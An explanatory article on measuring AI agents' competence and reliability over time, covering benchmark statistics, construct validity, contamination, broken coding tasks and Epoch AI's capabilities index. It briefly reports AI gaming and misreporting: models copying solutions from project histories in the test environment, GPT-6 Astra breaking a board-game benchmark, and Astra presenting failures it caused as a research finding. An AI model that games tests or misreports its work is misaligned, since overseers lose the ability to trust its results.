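# Measuring AI competence over time as a basis for trust

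## Competence, justified trust and the argument that links them

An AI system's competence is its standing ability to succeed at a given kind of task under stated conditions. It matters to companies, regulators and ordinary users because they must decide how far to depend on systems whose workings they mostly cannot inspect. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A developer typically runs it once on one version, before or at release, which makes it a one-off benchmark. Longitudinal monitoring means measuring the same system, or its successors, repeatedly while in use. Some systems also build up an operating record, which is a count of the tasks they attempted in real use and the outcomes of those tasks.

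Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to issue refunds without an employee's approval. An agent here is a language model that can use software, in this case to look up orders, change them and pay money back. This agent scored 90% on a customer-service test. Whether that is good enough depends on what the score measures and on several things that no test score covers.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this sort, built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer. The agent gets a written store policy and fifteen software tools, seven of which can change the shop's records, and has to settle 115 requests using a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the policy allows only one return or exchange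 per delivered order. The correct result is a return of the bottle alone. The agent passes only if a scoring program finds that the final database matches the task's one correct result and that the agent gave the customer the necessary figures.

### Capability, competence and reliability

If the agent gets the water bottle right once, that is weak evidence of competence. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same agent may handle a request correctly one time and fail the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the state of the world at the end of a trial its outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

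Capability is the best a system can do when conditions favour it. One way to approximate it is to allow many attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Reliability is how steadily a system performs across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k. Averaged over tasks, these probabilities are called pass@k and pass^k. With p at 90%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, but all three succeed only 73% of the time, and eight out of eight succeed only 43% of the time. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough and pass^k for customer-facing agents, which customers expect to work every time.

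Nobody can observe p directly, so Yao and colleagues run a task n times, count c successes, and calculate the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. For an agent that succeeds in six out of eight runs, the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 20/56, or about 36%.

An overall score of 90% does not determine p for any particular task, and this matters more to the retailer than the formula does. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every request, while another fails only on orders paid for by gift card, a tenth of the total, and fails on those every time. Both score 90%. The first has a 43% chance of getting a given task right eight times out of eight, while the second gets 90% of tasks right on every attempt, however many times the tester repeats them. The retailer can work around the second agent's errors by sending gift-card refunds to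 an employee, but no such rule helps with the first, because its errors could occur on any request.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's best models, it passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 2% on all eight. Its failures were therefore concentrated in tasks it had not mastered at all, while it had nearly mastered others. Those scores are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any agent.

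In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate, and averaging the results. The agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and the gift-card agent scores a perfect 1. An agent also scores 1 on a task it always fails, so the measure has to be used alongside a success rate. To measure robustness to wording, they rerun the tasks with rephrased instructions ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription") and divide the new success rate by the old one, capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8.

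Their definition of "reliability" is broader than the one above. Besides consistency and robustness, it includes predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). They took these dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous, and they hold that all four are independent of capability. A less capable system can be more dependable within its limits than a very capable one.

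Competence lies between a single performance and the best case, and it is always competence at a particular kind of task. Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of Sierra's retail, airline and telecom tasks on the first try. In March 2026 Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported results for customer support at an imaginary bank, where the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents. The best model passed 25.5% of the tasks. A few months later a newer model passed 37.4%, and passed 20.6% on all four of four attempts. The highest score in *τ³-Banking*, a later set of runs by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is 51.3%. All of these tasks are customer service, so a manager who concluded from the retail score that a model was good at customer service would badly overestimate its performance at the bank.

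An agent's competence depends on the conditions of the task as well as its subject. At the March launch, Sierra also tested the agent with the relevant documents supplied, and the highest score rose to about 40%. Any statement of the agent's competence at banking support has to include whether it must find the documents itself.

### The model and the system around it

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product that a developer builds around it. The retailer's refund system includes the model, the retailer's instructions, tools and filters, and any memory of earlier conversations. The software that supplies a model with its instructions, tools and memory is called its harness. Public leaderboards mostly rank models, and a model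 that ranks well may still fail once a developer connects it to a particular company's data and procedures.

The kind of failure also changes with how a model is used. A model on its own might invent a historical fact. The same weakness can make a customer-service chatbot invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might send the wrong refund or report one it never made.

A test of an agent has to include a harness, because a model without tools cannot issue a refund. Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. But a public benchmark normally uses its own harness, or one that the model's developer tuned for the benchmark. The 90% is therefore the score of a model and harness that the retailer may never run together.

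For the retailer, choosing a system includes choosing a host. Most companies reach a model through an endpoint, the named online address of a hosted model, and several firms may host the same model on different equipment and software. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to such hosts, compares them in its *τ²-Bench* runs, which use a successor to Yao and colleagues' test. It varies the host and keeps the airline tasks, the policy, the simulated customer and the grading the same. OpenRouter chose a test on which models generally do well so that differences between hosts would stand out. It also uses the same signals to decide where to send requests that involve tools.

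### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will perform. The retailer relies on its agent once it plans its staffing around the refunds the agent will handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins its analysis by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. For an AI system, trustworthiness means the properties that make it deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found that some researchers use the word for an objective attribute and others for a person's impression of one. The objective sense is more useful here, because under the other sense a good advertisement would make a system more trustworthy without changing the system.

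People can rely on something they do not trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that many programmers doubt the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway, so a count of accepted suggestions is a poor measure of trust. They set out an influential definition from organisational psychology, by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. While employees approve every refund, the retailer has exposed itself to very little. Switching the approvals off is the point at which it needs to trust the agent. (Philosophers often ask for more than this, and some doubt that anyone can trust a machine at all.)

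The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The retailer might trust its agent with refunds of up to $100 but not with an accusation of fraud.

Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, since people trust systems that do not deserve it and pass over sound ones whose behaviour they do not understand. There are therefore two ways to assess someone's trust. It is justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if it matches how trustworthy the system is.

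Baltes and colleagues distinguish justified trust from well-grounded trust with the case of a person who receives forged performance reports. Say the retailer hires its agent from a supplier that reports each month that the agent handled 98% of refunds correctly. The reports are detailed and the manager has no reason to doubt them, but the supplier made the numbers up and the real figure is 70%. The manager's trust is justified but badly grounded. A manager at a rival firm switches off approvals after a pleasant sales demonstration. Because that agent happens to be excellent, this manager's trust is well-grounded, but it isn't justified. Trust can also be badly grounded because it is too low, as when a firm rechecks every refund from an agent that never errs.

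Measurement can justify trust, but whether that trust is also well-grounded depends on the agent itself, including whether it still matches the measurements. If the supplier writes an honest report and the agent then changes, the manager may be in nearly the same position as if the report had been forged. This is the basic reason to measure more than once.

### From a score to trust: five assumptions

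The retailer reasons that it can let the agent issue refunds unsupervised because the agent scored 90%. This argument depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold. The following sections test them against the evidence.

1. The test measures the competence. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim for it. It can fail in odd ways: an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), since the right response to some requests is to leave the database alone. Yao and colleagues themselves note that an agent can pass after issuing a return the customer never confirmed, which breaks the store's policy. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a further worry, because the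 90% might then reflect memory.

2. The competence carries over to the user's tasks. The retailer's customers are not language models playing a part from a script. They send photographs, lose their order numbers and sometimes lie about whether the parcel arrived. The retailer also has its own policy, probably longer and less tidy than the one in the test.

3. The system in use is the one that the testers ran. The retailer may have written new instructions, connected different tools or picked a cheaper host. The company behind a hosted model may also alter it without changing its name.

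4. The tasks and surroundings have not shifted since the test. Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour, or in the tasks it meets, that makes old measurements less applicable. An agent that stays exactly as it was can still fall behind when the retailer rewrites its returns policy, or when fraudsters learn which stories work. Singapore AISI calls monitoring after release essential for this sort of reason: connected software, users' habits and the outside world all move.

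5. The remaining failures are tolerable, and nothing besides competence is needed. If the 90% held exactly, a retailer with 1,000 requests a day would mishandle 100 of them. Some would be small overpayments. In others the agent might promise terms that do not exist, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent policy. An average hides the difference. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for that reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still average out nicely. As for what else trust might require, Mehrotra and colleagues cite a list by the psychologist Bertram Malle on which competence is one element of trustworthiness among five, beside reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity.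 A refund agent could pay every customer the right amount and still leave no record from which an auditor could work out why.

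## What a single benchmark score shows

A score such as the refund agent's 90% is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. The team running the test makes a series of choices that affect this score. Another team could choose differently, for good reasons, and get a different score from the same model.

### How testers produce a score

SWE-Bench Pro, until recently a standard test of AI programmers, takes its tasks from the histories of real software projects. A program searches those histories for changes that added a feature, and each change becomes a task. The model gets a description of the feature and has to write the code. It passes if its code satisfies the tests for the new feature and leaves everything else working. Gathering tasks this way takes little effort and keeps them close to real work, but every ambiguity in the original descriptions remains in the benchmark.

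Next, the testers decide how to put each task to the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes how much the score can depend on this decision. Developers train chat models on text with particular markers for who is speaking, and a model may do far worse on a question without those markers. With Google's Gemma models, even how the testers handle the start-of-text marker can change the score a lot. On multiple-choice tests, the testers must also decide whether to let the model write an answer or to compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. Comparing probabilities is fast and repeatable, but it can give too high a score to a model that happens to suit the answer format.

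An agent also needs a harness. Digital Applied (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-Bench Pro in three agent systems, and the scores ranged from 50.2% to 55.4%. The comparison comes from a company blog, and chance could account for part of the spread. Testers who want a fair comparison between models put them all in the same plain harness, which then differs from what customers use. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with rival models on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, using a generic harness without protections that it normally deploys, including an automatic review of the agent's actions.

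Some testers run each task once, some average several runs, and some count only the best run. Counting only the best run comes closer to measuring capability than competence.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass. A program can check a number, a database or the results of software tests. When good answers can take many forms, testers use human experts, who are slow and expensive, or a second language model, whose biases affect the scores. El Filali and Bedar add that when members of the public pick the better of two answers, they may reward length and assertiveness over accuracy.

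A grader can reject correct work and accept bad work, and these errors can offset each other in the score. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70%, and the grader rejects a tenth of its correct work and accepts a fifth of its bad work. The measured score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, which is close to the true rate even though 13% of the verdicts are wrong. If another agent has the same true success rate but an unusual style, the grader might reject a fifth of its correct work while still accepting a fifth of its bad work, and it would score 62%.

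The last step is to average the results, normally with equal weight for every task. Suppose 60% of the tasks in the retailer's test are simple returns, which the agent gets right 98% of the time, and 40% are exchanges, which it gets right 78% of the time. The average is 90%. If exchanges make up 80% of the retailer's own requests, the same agent will succeed on 82% of all requests. A buyer can calculate this only with the separate success rates for returns and exchanges.

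### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score has some error because it depends on which tasks were selected. A different set of 500 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly higher or lower score. The standard error is the typical size of this fluctuation. For a success rate p measured on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in roughly 95% of samples, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

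Precision improves only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving that interval would take 2,000 tasks. On the 115 retail tasks that Yao and colleagues wrote, a score of 90% has a margin of about 5.5 points. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If fifty programming tasks come from one project, a model that misunderstands the project may fail many of them together, so the real margin is wider than the formula gives.

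Leaderboards commonly print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be luck. Suppose agent A scores 80% on 500 tasks and agent B scores 77% on 500 different ones. The errors in the two scores are unrelated, so their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add. A's lead is 3 points with a 95% margin of error of 5.1 points, so B could still be the better agent.

Now suppose both agents take the same 500 tasks. Most are easy for both or too hard for both, and only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help show which is better. If A alone passes 25 tasks and B alone passes 10, A again leads by 15 tasks out of 500, or 3 points. The standard error of that difference is now √(0.07 − 0.03²)/√500, or 1.2 points, where 0.07 is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. The margin is 2.3 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance. Because the tasks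 are the same, neither agent can get an easier set by luck. This reduces the standard error more when the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, and not at all when their failures are unrelated.

A company choosing between two agents should ask for task-by-task results as well as the two totals, because it can't calculate the paired margin from the totals alone.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

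The 3.5-point margin is for performance on tasks in general, but some leaderboard readers want to know about these 500 tasks in particular. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as AI 800-3 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which the test is sampled. NIST's summary, *New Report*, warns that evaluators often publish one figure without specifying which they mean.

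The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. A model that always passes 350 of the 500 tasks, passes another 100 half the time, and never passes the remaining 50 has an expected score of 80%. Only the 100 uncertain tasks can come out differently from run to run, so a single run measures the model's accuracy on this benchmark to within about 2 points. Ten runs per task narrow that to 0.6 points.

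A single run estimates generalized accuracy, or how well a model does on tasks in general, with an uncertainty of 3.5 points. Ten runs per task reduce that only to 3.0, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.9, because the remaining uncertainty is about tasks the benchmark doesn't include. Testers who want a more precise estimate need more tasks.

The same data can therefore show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also points out that the ordinary standard error formula suits generalized accuracy, and that applying it to benchmark accuracy gives margins of error that are too wide.

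NIST also fits a statistical model, called a generalized linear mixed model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, both estimated from the results. This method requires more assumptions than a plain average, but when they hold, it gives narrower margins of error. It also provides information about individual questions. NIST applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where chemistry was the hardest subject for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and language models have difficulty with different things, or the writers misjudged how hard the questions were even for people.

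On another of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The table problems varied widely in difficulty, but a model tended to get a given problem consistently right or consistently wrong. The argument questions were more similar in difficulty, and the models' results on the same question varied more from one attempt to the next.

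Generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. If the retailer's customers ask for something else, the margin of error does not apply to their requests.

### Whether the test measures the ability

A test can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, which is a failure of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) systematically reviews how benchmark makers deal with this problem. Expert reviewers used a common codebook to assess 445 language model benchmarks. For each one, they examined the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the tasks that stood in for it, the scoring, and the claims its makers drew from the results.

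*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports from the review that about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured. Most also lacked the statistical checks of validity that designers of exams for people routinely use. If a benchmark's makers call it a test of "reasoning" without specifying what that covers, no result could show that the test fails to measure it, and a buyer cannot tell whether refund disputes involve the same ability.

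Most of the review's recommendations follow from this. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon and measure only that, choose tasks that represent it, examine the failures, and argue openly that the test is valid. Measuring only the phenomenon is harder than it sounds. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, includes a question on which the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so the question measured how a model formats its answer.

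Tasks can also be artificial. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, the forerunner of SWE-Bench Pro. Press judges a benchmark's usefulness by whether a system that solved it would make anyone more productive. Fixing a reported software bug meets that standard, since programmers do it every day, but sorting sentences into 19 categories of feeling probably doesn't.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings, also criticizes the habit of testing models only once and only on text, even though models now handle images and work alongside people and other software. For the retailer, a text-only score doesn't measure whether the agent can judge customers' photographs.

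### Contamination

Contamination is hard to avoid because language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and most benchmarks are public. SWE-bench Verified, which most developers had quoted at model launches since 2024, consists of real bug reports and the fixes programmers wrote for them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro.

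Answers can leak in other ways too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which were available in the test environment (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break a board-game benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

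One way to check whether a model is relying on memory is to test it on something too new to have memorised. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old and has a great deal of advice online. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Epoch then tested models on the sequel, released in 2026, and Astra won 35% at the hardest setting (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so we can't tell from the two figures how much memory helped with the original, but they make it unlikely that memory was the whole explanation.

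Another way is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced by NIST in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Researchers and specialists contribute the data and receive a comparison of how leading models perform on it. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions, and outsiders find many of the faults in public benchmarks.

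### Saturation and faulty tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. This now happens within months. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. El Filali and Bedar, following Press, consider a benchmark dead on arrival if the best model scores 80% at launch, and they recommend that its score at launch be between 0.1% and 10%.

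That advice suits people who want to follow the leading models. A buyer may instead want a test of ordinary tasks on which a good agent scores close to 100%. As scores rise, however, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the failures. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December study of MMLU, a long-used test of general knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 of its questions and found 63 with the wrong official answer, about 1.2%. These errors hardly matter for a model that scores 60%, but they could account for nearly a quarter of the failures of a model that scores 95%, since it fails only one question in twenty.

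The two coding benchmarks had far worse problems. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Those faulty tasks made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, at a time when the best model was failing 19%. Models may therefore have been able to make most of the remaining gains only by guessing what faulty tests would accept.

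Five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, OpenAI audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

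There were four kinds of fault. Some tests required details of the code that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out a requirement that the tests enforced, and others misled the model. These three kinds make good work fail. In the fourth kind, the tests check too little, so unfinished work passes. The two reviews differed most on this last kind, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%.

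OpenAI traces the faults to how the makers gathered the tasks. The original descriptions were part of long conversations between programmers, who could ask each other what they meant. The original tests checked one particular change and weren't designed to accept every other way of doing the job.

The estimate of 30% looks solid, partly because OpenAI was overturning its own advice. It may even be low, since the closer reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. This makes the 80.3% score hard to interpret. If about 219 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so even if it solved every sound one, it also passed about 75 broken ones. It may have passed weak tests with faulty code, guessed what the strict tests required, or known the original code. Only the guessing involves anything like programming skill, and none of these would help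 a customer.

Faulty tasks are a real problem and can also change how models rank, but one striking example is not good evidence of how much they matter. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of GSM8K's items have errors, and that without them DeepSeek-R1 rises from ninth to second place among eleven models, with its score going from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removing items cannot produce that jump by itself. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed question, its new score would be 80.9 divided by 91.2, or 88.7%, which would put it seventh. Something else must have changed as well, perhaps the grading of the remaining questions.

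Epoch AI now reviews the benchmarks themselves. In October 2026 it published reviews of eight, marking one as verified and three as flawed. It lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Whether scores predict useful work

Many of these faults would matter less to a buyer if agents with high scores reliably did useful work. Several organisations have tested whether they do by giving agents real jobs and judging the results as an employer or client would.

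The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web development. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, though models of the same generation scored far higher on tests of knowledge or code. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later figures of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. This sixfold rise is fast, but it is not all due to the models, because the newer ones also had better harnesses.

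*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on eleven tasks of the sort Epoch AI's staff do, including designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected outright if a person had handed it in.

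Automatic grading easily misses some of the mistakes the models made. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart too crowded to read. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal is clear, than at work that calls for judgement.

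In November Epoch repeated the exercise with the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but neither they nor any other model tested met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A model can meet most of the criteria for a piece of work and still rarely produce usable work. If there are ten criteria and the model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. For half of its work to need no correction, it would have to meet each criterion about 93% of the time. Scores on benchmarks that award partial credit can therefore rise for years before anyone can stop checking the work, and then the need for checking may fall quite quickly.

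Epoch's results are weaker evidence than they appear, though, because they come from single attempts at only eleven tasks at one small research organisation. The choice of tasks also biases the results against the models. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove every task that a model masters, models will keep failing the remaining tasks, however much they improve.

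In programming, *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. The company licensed private code from working businesses, so models could not have found the solutions on the internet, and set tasks such as fixing bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, while the best model on the public SWE-Bench Pro scored 80.3%. But Real-SWE had only ten tasks, with eight runs each. If success depended entirely on the task, the margin of error would be about 30 points, and at best it would be 11. The gap between the two scores is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

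These results suggest that benchmarks sort models into rough tiers much better than they predict how much work a model can do unsupervised. In Epoch's October test, open-weight models, which trail the leaders on benchmarks, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Rankings within the top tier are less reliable. Fable 5.1 scored three points lower than GPT-6 Astra on the index but tied with it on the work. The retailer could reasonably use public scores to draw up a shortlist, but not to predict how many refunds an agent will get wrong.

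### The case for one-off benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). They are worth fixing because they do several things that no record of real use can.

The main advantage of a benchmark is that it keeps the tasks, reference answers and scoring fixed, so only the system varies. In live service, an agent that handles 95% of requests well may be better than one that handles 90%, or it may just have easier customers. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) makes this control central to its case for benchmarks written in and for Latin America. Public bodies there buy systems built by companies elsewhere, and without a test of their own they have to rely on the seller's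 claims. Once local experts have written a test, any institution can run it on any system. The argument comes from a company that is building a collection of such benchmarks, but it would hold for any buyer without a laboratory. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) criticises how much people read into benchmarks, but grants that without benchmarks the recent pace of AI progress would be harder to detect or reproduce.

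Benchmarks are also cheap to run. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from a group of official evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends automated tests because they scale and treat different models consistently. Testers can cut the cost further by borrowing a technique from school examinations and choosing each question according to the answers so far. A question is most informative when the system has an even chance of getting it right. On the usual statistical model, a question it has a 98% chance of getting right carries about a thirteenth as much information, which is also why a saturated benchmark measures ability poorly. Truong and colleagues cite work on 172 language models in which this method came within 2% of the full benchmark scores while using between 1% and 18% of the questions. With so few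 questions, each faulty one distorts the score more, so the saving depends on checking them first.

The most important advantage for the retailer is that mistakes in the test harm no one. If an agent sends ten thousand wrong refunds to imaginary customers, the company loses only computing time. The testers can also make rare events more frequent. A skilled fraudster might appear in the live service twice a year, which costs the company money each time and is too rare to teach it much, but a test can include two hundred of them in an afternoon.

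When a retailer uses a benchmark to screen agents, a low score is often more useful than a high one. An agent that fails a third of simple, well-checked refund tasks under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better with real customers, so the retailer can reject it immediately. Passing every task justifies only a trial in which an employee still approves the payments.

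## Retesting successive versions for ability and reliability

Suppose the supplier of the retailer's refund agent releases a new version every few months, and the retailer tests each one. If the retailer keeps the same test, the scores stop rising once the agent passes nearly everything, even if the agent keeps improving. If it switches to a harder test, the scores fall even though the agent is no worse. Researchers who track AI over years have the same problem. Even a hard test such as SWE-Bench Pro can saturate within months, so they have to change tests along the way, and raw scores from before and after a change are not comparable.

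### A common scale for different tests

Designers of school examinations deal with this through item response theory, which places test-takers and questions on one scale. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker gets a question right is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

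Suppose the retailer has an old test with a difficulty of 0 and a new test of unknown difficulty, both with a slope of 1. For simplicity, each test counts as one big question, and the pass rate p is the chance of success. Last year's agent passed 50% of the old test, so its ability is 0. The spring version took both tests and passed 88% of the old one and 27% of the new one. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2 for 88% and about −1 for 27%. The spring version therefore has an ability of 2, and the new test has a difficulty of 3. The autumn version takes only the new test and passes 73%, which puts its ability one unit above the difficulty, at 4. The retailer can now compare the autumn version with last year's agent, even though they never took the same test.

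The old test had stopped being useful. By the same numbers, the autumn version would pass about 98% of it and a version one unit better about 99%, a difference that sampling error could easily hide. On the new test, those two versions would score 73% and 88%.

The comparison depends on the spring version, the only one that took both tests. If it had seen some of the new test's answers in training, its 27% would be too high, the new test would seem easier than it is, and the method would underestimate the autumn version's ability. When many models take overlapping sets of tests, one misleading score matters less. The method also assumes that a single number can describe ability, which is only roughly true of a model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at programming.

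### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this idea to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and an ability for each model, jointly from the scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

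In data from September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record-setting models of this period are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's straight-line fit for these models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for record-setting models without such training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on the index became 90% faster in April 2024. The speed-up looks well established, but its date and size depend on how the analyst divides the models.

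The best score is now 173, according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*. The line fitted to models released up to June predicts about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. The current record is about four months ahead of the trend, but it is within that interval, so it does not necessarily mean the trend has changed.

Some of that lead may come from how the scores are calculated, because every new result changes the whole fit. The same Claude Opus 4.5 model had 150.0 points in the September data and has 152 now. It was just behind GPT-5 Pro in September and is now a point ahead. Comparisons between models should use values from the same day's fit, since last year's values are on a slightly different scale.

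The index also has sampling error. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the September estimates for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Pro all lie inside it. Developers' own results may overstate their models' abilities, so Epoch AI adds tests it runs itself and results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI can't correct for developers who train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it has some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more.

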